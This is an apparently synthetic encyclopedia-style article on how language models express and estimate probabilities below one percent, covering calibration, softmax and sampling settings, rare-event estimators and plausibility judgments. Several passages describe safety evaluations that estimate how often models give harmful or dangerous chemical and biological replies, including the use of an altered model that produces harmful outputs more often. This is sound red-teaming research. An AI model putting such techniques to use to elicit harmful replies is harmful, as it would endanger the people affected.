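# How language models express and represent probabilities below one percent

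## What a probability below one percent means for a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce probabilities in two main ways. They compute one for every word or word fragment that could come next in a text, and they write one out as an ordinary number when a user asks how likely something is. The computed probabilities are routinely below one percent, because a model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of possible continuations and most of them fit badly. Written probabilities below one percent come up when people ask about plane crashes, rare side effects of a drug, or the failure of a particular bank this year. The two kinds of probability come from different steps and may disagree. Most published research has tested them somewhere between 5% and 95%,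 so claims about lower probabilities often rest on extrapolation.

### Token probability, stated probability and sampling rate

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a symbol. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The small models studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so an even split would give each token a probability of about 0.002%. To generate text, the system samples one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that researchers computed such probabilities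 with purely statistical methods, known as N-gram models, before they used neural networks.

The token probability is the probability of one particular next token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a whole piece of text gives its string probability, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write as

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

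where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the continuation. Products like this shrink fast. Ten tokens at 50% each already give a string probability just under 0.1%, so a perfectly ordinary sentence can have a minute one. Software therefore usually reports the logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum.

A stated probability, which papers call a verbalized probability, is the number a model writes when someone asks how likely something is. Its digits are tokens with their own token probabilities, which are separate from the value the digits spell out. For example, a model might give the string "0.024%" a probability of 95% as the answer to a question. The stated probability is then 0.024%, and the 95% measures only how likely the model is to write that answer.

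The sampling rate is how often a certain output comes back when the same prompt is run many times. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45% and "0" otherwise. It answered "1" in 2 of 100 independent calls.

If the model answers immediately after the prompt and the sampling step uses the probabilities unaltered, the sampling rate approaches the string probability over many runs. In practice, at least one of these conditions usually fails. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that many current models first write a long passage of reasoning, which may settle the choice before the answer begins. Their settings for Alibaba's Qwen3 models also limit sampling at each step to at most 20 tokens, and only to the most likely ones that together make up 95% of the probability. These limits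 would almost always exclude a token at 0.02%, and its sampling rate would then be zero however many times anyone ran the prompt.

### Four of a kind

These quantities can be compared with the probability of drawing four of a kind in a five-card poker hand, which can be calculated exactly. There are 13 possible ranks for the four matching cards and 48 possible fifth cards, which makes 624 such hands out of 2,598,960 possible hands. The probability is therefore 0.024%, or 1 in 4,165.

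| Quantity | How to obtain it | Value if it matched the deck |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Ask for the chance of four of a kind in five cards and read the number in the reply | 0.024% |
| String probability | Supply the text "She drew five cards from a shuffled deck, and her hand was" and multiply the token probabilities of "four of a kind" | 0.024% |
| Sampling rate | Ask for a random five-card hand and its type, in 100,000 separate runs, and count | About 24 runs |

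Only the first row has an unambiguous right answer. The string probability covers just one wording of the event, so a full comparison would add the probabilities of the others, such as "quads" and "four kings and a six". Four of a kind also makes up a far larger share of the hands people write about than of the hands they draw, because people rarely write about a hand with nothing in it. To predict human text well, a model should probably give the phrase more than 0.024% here.

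The sampling rate is also hard to measure when it is very low. If a model produced four of a kind at the true odds, 100 runs would have a 98% chance of producing none, and 1,000 runs would have a 79% chance. As Wu and Hilton observe, once a probability falls well below 1 in n, a sample of size n almost always contains no instances of the event, so it cannot distinguish one tiny probability from another. Yang and Zhang's 100 calls are ample for detecting a gap between 45% and 2%, but they could not have resolved anything below 1%.

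*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) compared token probabilities with exact odds in ten games of chance and random choices, two of which have true probabilities below one percent. For "Pick a month and day", each date should have a probability of about 0.27%. The dates that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked had an average token probability of 36%, which fell to 2.8% when the prompt explicitly asked for a random choice. For a dart thrown at a map, each country should have a probability of 0.4%, but the countries the model picked averaged 23%, and 19% when the prompt explicitly asked for a random choice. These averages come from five runs each and cover only the answers the model gave, which are likely to be the ones it favoured. They show that the model gave those answers too much probability, but provide little information about the hundreds of dates it did not pick.

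Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning switched off, and read the probabilities of all ten digits at the first output token. Each should have been 10%. OLMo3-7B-Think, an openly released reasoning model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69% and the digit 1 only 0.02%. Its base model, before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. So a model can give a token a probability far below one percent even when the event it represents should happen one time in ten.

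A model can state a probability correctly even when the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes don't match. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model told in its prompt that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will repeat that figure when asked, but its log-probabilities for "heads" and "tails" will not match it. It is reasonable to guess that the same mismatch occurs at 0.024%, but this evidence covers only the 70% case.

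Some published rates well below one percent are failure rates across many different prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 100,000 variants of each of several school arithmetic problems. The model failed on 0.0254% of the variants of one problem, or about 1 in 4,000. Each variant was a separate prompt, scored by a majority vote of 16 answers, so this figure is not the sampling rate for any single prompt. A model with such a low average can still fail repeatedly on a few prompts, and the failures in this study were far from evenly spread. On another of the problems, about 82% of the same model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

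### Why ratios matter more than differences

Probabilities of 1% and 0.01% differ by less than one percentage point but by a factor of 100, and in most uses of small probabilities the factor matters more. Suppose an accident would cost $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.01%, so a $20,000 safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying at the higher probability but not at the lower one. Similarly, a company that ignores risks below 0.1% would consider the accident at 1% but ignore it at 0.01%.

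An error of one percentage point also matters more when the true probability is small. If a model states 51% for an event whose true probability is 50%, few people would mind. If it states 1.024% for four of a kind, whose true probability is 0.024%, its estimate is about 43 times too high. If a casino offered $10,000 for the hand, the expected cost would be $2.40 per deal, but the model's figure would put it at $102.

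Log-probabilities also make this kind of comparison easy because they turn equal ratios into equal distances. In natural logarithms, 1% is −4.6, four of a kind is −8.3 and 0.01% is −9.2. The step from 1% to 0.01% is as long as the step from 0.01% to 0.0001%. Wu and Hilton estimated probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, and scored their estimates with a rule that depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate. Squared error would barely have penalized an estimate that was wrong by many orders of magnitude.

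The ratio between two small probabilities matters when the loss is very large or the event has many chances to happen. For a harmless event, the difference between one in a million and two in a million is unimportant. A widely used model gives events many chances to happen. Over a million queries, Kim and colleagues' reliability levels of 99.9% and 99.999% mean 1,000 failures and 10 failures, respectively. The direction of an error can also matter. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) argue that an underestimate can miss a real way for a system to fail, while an overestimate raises false alarms, so an estimate ten times too low may deserve a quite different penalty from one ten times too high.

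### Calibration and the rule of three

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define this for answers: among the predictions a model makes with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct. Similarly, events to which a model gives a 1% probability should happen about one time in a hundred. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one, and calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. A model that gave a probability of 0.5% to every drug side effect on a list would be perfectly calibrated if 1 in 200 of them occurred, but its predictions wouldn't show which side effects were more likely than others.

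Any of the three quantities can be well or badly calibrated, so anyone testing calibration has to specify which one they are measuring. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all three on the same 1,000 exam questions per language. Earlier comparisons of stated and token probabilities had conflicting results about which is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. But this work is about confidence in answers and gives little direct evidence on rare events.

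Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, is of little help below one percent. It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps. If a model states 1% for 10,000 events and one of them happens, the gap is only 0.99 of a percentage point, which would be excellent calibration anywhere else on the scale, but the model has overstated the risk a hundredfold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the related point that AI agents can take certain actions with very low probability without this showing up in the standard metrics.

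Even with a better measure, checking a very small probability takes many cases. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent cases. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the event has not happened in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for any n above 30. By this rule, supporting "below 1%" takes about 300 cases without the event, "below 0.1%" takes 3,000, and "below 0.01%" takes 30,000.

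Those numbers are minimums, and they assume that the event never occurs in the sample. Someone who wanted to show by dealing cards that four of a kind has a probability below 0.1% would need 3,000 hands without one. The true probability is well below 0.1%, but the chance of dealing 3,000 hands without a four of a kind is only 49%. If one appears, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hands, so the dealer needs about 4,700 hands. Measuring a small probability takes far more trials than bounding it. Estimating the probability of four of a kind with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 416,000 hands, and Kim and colleagues calculate that the same precision for a failure rate of 0.001% takes 10 million runs.

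An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. After 300 hands without four of a kind, the bound is 1%, about 42 times the true probability of 0.024%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such bounds in later decisions to be safe can end up worse off, and recommends combining the data with whatever else they know. With a deck of cards, that other knowledge is enough on its own, because counting the possible hands gives the exact probability.

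For most questions people ask a model, no such count exists, and many of them concern events that can happen only once. A tester then has to pool different forecasts, say 30,000 events to which the model gave 0.01% each, and wait for all of them to resolve. About three should happen if the forecasts are right. The events also need to be independent, and bank failures in the same year, for example, would not be. The pooled result also tests only the average probability. If half the events really had a probability of 0.001% and the other half 0.019%, the model would pass even though it overstated the first group's probability tenfold and understated the second's by almost half.

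## How small token probabilities arise and how they are measured

### From logits to probabilities

Logits, a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter. If one token's logit is d higher than another's, it is exp(d) times as likely.

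Suppose a model has only two options, "yes" and "no", and the logit for "no" is lower by d. The probability of "no" is then 1 / (1 + exp(d)). For a probability of 0.1%, exp(d) has to be 999, so d is about 6.9. For one in a million, exp(d) is 999,999 and d is about 13.8. Each further tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 to d. Under this formula, the probability can get as close to zero as you like but never reaches it.

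Many tiny probabilities can add up to a large one across a full vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, if one token's logit were about 10.8 higher than every other token's, each of the others would have a probability of about 1 in 96,500, but their combined probability would be about half. Real logits are much less even than this, but unlikely tokens can still have a significant combined probability when each one's is negligible.

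### Settings that change small probabilities

The temperature setting divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. At T = 0.5, every gap between logits doubles, and in the two-option example a probability of 0.1% falls to about one in a million, while 30% falls only to 15.5%. At T = 2, the gaps halve and 0.1% becomes about 3.1%. At temperature 0, the system always picks the token with the highest logit.

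Truncation, such as the limits that Gu and colleagues set for Qwen3, removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling limits the number of tokens kept, and top-p sampling limits their combined probability. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With top-p at 95%, this multiplies them by a factor of at most about 1.05. Measuring the unaltered model's rare outputs by sampling therefore requires a temperature of 1 and no truncation. Reported log-probabilities may come from before or after these steps, depending on the software.

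Low-precision arithmetic has a smaller effect. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. For logits between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, and a step of that size changes a small probability by 13%. Rounding to the nearest value moves a logit by at most half a step, so a token with a true softmax probability of 0.024% could come out anywhere from about 0.0225% to 0.0255%. This error is too small to confuse 0.1% with 0.01%, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are about equally rare. Another 16-bit format, float16, has no positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a probability of one in a billion would round to zero, although float16 can store its natural logarithm, about −20.7.

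Companies' interfaces also limit what users can see. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token in the reply, plus up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. Documentation from LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, lists the top 20 for OpenAI's models and a range of 1 to 20 for Google's. If the 20 listed tokens add up to 99.7%, the others share the remaining 0.3%, and none can be more likely than the last one listed. This puts an upper bound on an unlisted token's probability but doesn't give an estimate. With an openly released model, anyone with suitable hardware can compute the probability of every token.

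### Do the probabilities match the language?

A token probability can be read exactly from a model, but it may differ from how often the text really occurs. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell made an artificial language for which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated whatever it generated as the language, so a sentence's true probability was its string probability under that model. "So what's going to happen?" came to about 1 in 36 million, and a longer sentence about fisheries to about 1 in 10¹⁸.

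They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. The error almost disappeared for sentences in the training set by about the fifth pass through the data, but it remained for new sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced this remaining error, though the improvement eventually levelled off. The models did better on artificial languages that spread their probability more evenly.

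To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. After enough edits, the model assigned the sentences too much probability. It was therefore giving ill-formed sentences some of the probability that belonged to rare but well-formed ones.

Part of this result was inevitable, because when test sentences come from the true distribution, the average of log(model probability / true probability) cannot be positive for any model. Any imperfect model will therefore underestimate probabilities on average. The informative findings are that the error grew with rarity, that more data did not remove it, and that the excess probability went to garbled text.

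Later work has found that larger models can put much less probability on strings that never occurred in their training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that, when dividing probability among 18 arithmetic strings, a model with 3.5 million parameters put about a third of it on such unseen strings, while one with 86 million parameters put only 0.3% there. Arithmetic has far fewer acceptable continuations than ordinary prose, so this share may not fall as quickly for prose.

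Ill-formed text can have a high probability. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) searched for completions that would be very hard to read from TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Many of these completions consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times. No person would write such text, but the model gave it a fairly high string probability because once a repetition has started, each further repeat is likely.

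These studies measured probabilities far below one percent, but in small models. Neither of the newer studies compares a large current model's probabilities with known sentence probabilities, so applying LeBrun and colleagues' result to such a model is an extrapolation.

### One output, many outputs, many prompts

A tester with access to a model's logits can supply an exact prompt and output and get the output's string probability in a single pass through the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for specific sentences containing harmful instructions. The method takes the same amount of computation for a probability of 1% as for one of 10⁻³⁰.

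People usually want the probability of a kind of output, such as any harmful reply. There are far too many possible replies to add up their string probabilities one by one. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a chosen sentence directly, but to estimate the probability that a keyword appeared anywhere in a reply, they had to sample replies and count how many contained it.

Even when the output is a single token, its probability over a whole distribution of prompts has to be estimated. Wu and Hilton used random prompts of 21 to 34 tokens, and there are too many possible prompts of that length for any computer to run a model on all of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so one prompt is a poor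 guide to the rest. If 999 prompts each had a probability of 1 in 100 million and one had a probability of 10%, the average would be about 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the typical value.

### Why plain sampling fails

Wu and Hilton measured how often a random prompt makes a model choose a particular token. They set the temperature to 0, so that all the randomness came from the prompt, and drew prompts from eight sources, including English words, fragments of Python code and random hexadecimal characters. Their models had one, two and four layers, far fewer than the dozens in large models. For each model and source, they tested up to 256 tokens with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method about 65,536 runs of the model.

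Plain sampling estimates a token's probability by drawing, for example, 65,536 prompts, counting how many produce the token and dividing by 65,536. If the model chooses the token for 1 in 10 million prompts, the expected count is 0.0066, and both the count and the estimate are zero 99.3% of the time. In nearly all the other cases the count is one and the estimate is 1 in 65,536, about 150 times too high. The average over many repetitions would be right, but any single estimate is useless. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true probability would take about a billion prompts.

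### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. If P is the original distribution, the tester chooses a substitute, Q, that produces the event more often. After drawing n samples from Q, the tester gives each sample x that shows the event a weight of P(x)/Q(x), gives every other sample zero, and takes the average:

estimated probability = (1/n) × (sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the samples that show the event).

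Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under P but 1 in 10 under Q, and every sample that contains it is 10,000 times as likely under Q. About 100 of 1,000 samples from Q will contain the event. Each is weighted by 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Its standard error is about 10% of its value. Plain sampling from P would need around 10 million samples to be as precise.

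The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every output that shows the event and is possible under P. But if Q rarely produces an important type of these outputs, most batches of samples will miss it, and their estimates will be too low with nothing in the samples to show the error.

Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Their Q was an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often. They had first tested how much ordinary safety tests miss by giving five open models 313 harmful requests and having an automated judge rate the replies. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when they always took its most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

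Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report using it to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time. The comparison is weak at that level, however, because they checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, which would contain only about one harmful reply.

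Dorman and colleagues also fixed the prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros, and looked for completions with extreme values of a measured property, such as reading difficulty. Their Q multiplies the original probability of each completion by exp(−λφ), where φ is the property and λ controls how strongly Q favours extreme values. Since they could not draw from Q directly, they used a random walk. At each step the program cuts the current completion at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that makes the walk visit completions in proportion to their probability under Q. They ran walks with several values of λ and combined the results.

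The random walks were compared with 4.2 million direct samples, with each method using roughly 400 million generated tokens. Direct sampling produced no completions in most of the extreme range, while the random walks reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower. Doubling the length of the walks changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, so these estimates are probably accurate only to the nearest order of magnitude. For a property like reading difficulty, the random-walk method needs only the text of the completions, so it works even when only a limited list of log-probabilities is available.

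Wu and Hilton tried two choices of Q, the distribution from which prompts are sampled. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates which tokens at each position of the prompt tend to raise the target token's logit, samples those tokens more often, and refines the calculation over 256 batches. It treats the positions separately, so it misses cases where two tokens raise the logit only in combination. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high target logit. ITGIS gave better estimates for the one-layer model and MHIS for the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

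### Estimating without finding an example

ITGIS and MHIS can give an estimate above zero only if they find a prompt that produces the token. Finding one can be much harder than estimating the probability. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Hash functions of this kind are designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if they were random.

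Their alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. In these models, the last set is a list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates all its logits. QLD works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the 512 final activations for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
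3. Find the smallest change from the average activations that would make the model choose the target token. This gives a direction in the 512-dimensional space.
4. Split each recorded set of activations into two parts: the part along that direction, and everything else.
5. Combine every first part with every second part, and calculate what fraction of the combinations would produce the target token.

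The last step recombines the two parts of 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and sorting avoids checking them one by one. In the best case, when both parts contribute equally to the event, estimating a probability of one in 100 million takes around 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If only one part matters, recombination doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but step 2 only makes them uncorrelated. If extreme values of both tend to occur together, or tend not to, the artificial samples will contain that combination too rarely or too often. Wu and Hilton found that giving QLD many more samples improved it only to a level still below importance sampling, and concluded that the independence assumption limited it.

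Parulekar and Liu, writing in July 2026, also work with activations, but replace the recombination with a method called adaptive multilevel splitting. It breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. If 40% of samples pass each of 20 successive thresholds, for example, the probability of passing them all is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. Their version, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), starts by fitting a probability distribution to activations from 65,536 random prompts. It then takes these steps:

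1. Take 2,000 sets of activations and score each by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. A positive score means that the model would choose the target.
2. Set a threshold that about 40% of the scores exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that would take its score below the threshold.
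5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived.

The estimate depends on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu use one with heavy tails, which allows extreme activations much more often than a normal distribution does. In a test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, 8% of their estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% with a normal distribution. The random steps can also reach activations that no real prompt would produce, and QLD has the same weakness. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token.

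### How accurate the estimates are

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is p/r − ln(p/r) − 1, where p is the true probability and r is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero, which importance sampling often produces, gives an infinite loss. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities.

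After that adjustment, MHIS had an average loss of 1.48 on the four-layer model, the same as if every estimate were about 11 times too high. QLD had a loss of 2.16. Using the same best guess for every token, which is all that plain sampling could achieve here, had a loss of 2.62, equivalent to a 36-fold overestimate. MHIS was therefore much better than a constant guess but still far from precise. These figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because in practice nobody would have the true probabilities needed for the adjustment.

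Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss to avoid the adjustment. For a true probability p and an estimate r, it is

B = ∫ from p to r of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

multiplied by p^(α − 2 − γ) and averaged over all the tokens. It has three settings:

- ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.
- α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both cost about 3.0. Above 1.5, underestimates cost more. At 2, with ε at zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.
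- γ gives extra weight to the rarest events. At zero, being wrong by a given factor costs about the same whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or one in a billion.

For every setting, the true probability still gets the best score. The results for the four-layer model show how much the choice of loss matters:

| Method | Itakura–Saito loss after adjustment (Wu and Hilton) | New loss, α = 1.5 (Parulekar and Liu) | New loss, α = 2 (Parulekar and Liu) |
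|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | Not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column. Importance sampling goes from best to worst mainly because some of its estimates are zero. With the ε values used here, an estimate of zero for a one-in-10-million event receives a penalty of about 330 at α = 1.5 and about 300,000 at α = 2. A larger ε would make those penalties much smaller, so these scores partly reflect a choice about how heavily to penalize zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the original QLD code, which improved its results.

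QLD and GA-AMLS swap ranks between the last two columns. QLD tends to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens, but this adds little to the loss when the loss mainly penalizes underestimates. GA-AMLS is more accurate on average but sometimes estimates far too low. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer QLD, while someone with limited time to investigate false alarms might prefer GA-AMLS.

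Both methods make large errors that vary from token to token. In repeated tests, the standard deviation of the error across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to over 1,000 for GA-AMLS, depending on the model and the source of prompts, and from a factor of 4 to about 60 for QLD. Repeating an estimate for the same token usually changed it by 25% or less, so running either method again would not show how large the error is.

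Wu and Hilton estimated the "true" probabilities from about 4.3 billion random prompts. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that sample, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%, compared with 15% for a one-in-100-million event. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least reliable of these estimates, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5 with γ at zero, although it kept its advantage when they gave extra weight to the rarest of the remaining tokens.

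### From a few prompts to many

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from a large number of prompts by testing a small number and extrapolating. They measure the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour in question, then track how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that if p is the highest probability among n prompts, −ln p should shrink by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

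Suppose the highest probability is about one in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. If this pattern continues, the next two values would be 6.1 and 4.1, giving forecasts of about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so the forecast is sensitive to which prompts that set contains.

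They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using prompts written to elicit dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

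Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly, however small it was. They also tried the method on the probability that a reply would contain a keyword, but sampled only 100 to 500 replies per prompt, so they could not have measured any probability below 0.2%. In all the tests, they assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts, but people trying to misuse a model may change their prompts until one works.

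## Whether text probabilities separate unlikely events from impossible ones

Language models assign a tiny probability to almost every sentence, whether it describes something ordinary, rare or impossible. These probabilities could still separate unlikely events from impossible ones if models consistently gave lower probabilities to sentences about impossible events than to sentences about unlikely ones. This is hard to test because a sentence's probability also depends on its length, its wording, and what people choose to write about.

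### Two sentences about a plane

Suppose a model has read "The plane" and gives the following token probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Continuation | Token probabilities | String probability |
|---|---|---|
| "crashed." | 3% × 20% | 0.6% |
| "landed without incident." | 4% × 2% × 30% × 50% | 0.012% |

The model assigns the crash 50 times the probability of the uneventful landing, although airliners land safely over a million times for every crash.

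The difference is partly due to length, since the landing takes four tokens, counting the full stop, and the crash takes only two. A common correction is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens. This gives a geometric mean probability per token of 7.7% for the crash and 10.5% for the landing, so the landing now ranks higher. But these averages are not the probability of any piece of text, let alone of an event.

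As with four of a kind, several wordings share the probability of a safe landing, including "landed safely" and "touched down on time". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for pairs such as "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. If all the wordings together come to 2% for a safe landing and 1% for a crash, the landing is now ahead, but only by two to one.

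The rest of the gap comes from what people choose to write about. News outlets report plane crashes but rarely safe landings, a pattern known as reporting bias. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. They argue that string probabilities would match event probabilities only if the training text consisted entirely of faithful reports, in proportion to how often things happen. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings is also not straightforward. For example, they ask which outcome of a coin toss "probably heads" should count towards, and by how much.

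### Why researchers compare matched sentences

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formula that separates some of these influences:

P(s) = sum over m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where s is the sentence, m is the message the writer wants to express, and g is 1 if the writer expresses it grammatically and 0 if there is an error. P(m) is the probability that someone expresses the message, so reporting bias is already inside it. It can outweigh grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people rarely write about several moons.

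If two sentences have the same message, P(m) is the same for both, so any remaining difference in their probabilities reflects grammar. With such pairs, GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When Hu, Wilcox and colleagues pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence was more probable than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length and word frequency. No cut-off on uncorrected string probability can separate nonsense from meaningful sentences, because probability shrinks with length, which makes any short piece of nonsense more probable than many long sentences that make sense.

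To apply the same reasoning to events, researchers keep the grammar fixed and change what happens. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models they tested almost always scored the possible event higher. They were less consistent when the reversed event was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". A sentence's score also correlated less strongly with the score of a synonymous sentence than with that of its passive version, so wording still had an effect.

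*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with six models of seven billion parameters. The sensible sentence had the higher string probability in 93% to 97% of the pairs with an impossible alternative and 71% to 82% of those with an unlikely one. The sensible sentence always described an ordinary event, so these accuracies don't show whether a model would rank an unlikely event above an impossible one.

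### Four categories of event

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested whether text probabilities separate unlikely events from impossible ones. They wrote 70 openings, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. Impossible endings break a law of nature, while inconceivable ones put an abstract idea where the sentence needs a physical thing. They also used an ungrammatical ending as a baseline for the models.

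| Type of ending | "smashing a pumpkin using …" | "chilling a drink using …" | "baking a cake inside …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | a hammer | ice | an oven |
| Improbable | a boulder | snow | an airfryer |
| Impossible | a leaf | fire | a freezer |
| Inconceivable | a number | yesterday | a sigh |
| Ungrammatical | remember | onto | grasp |

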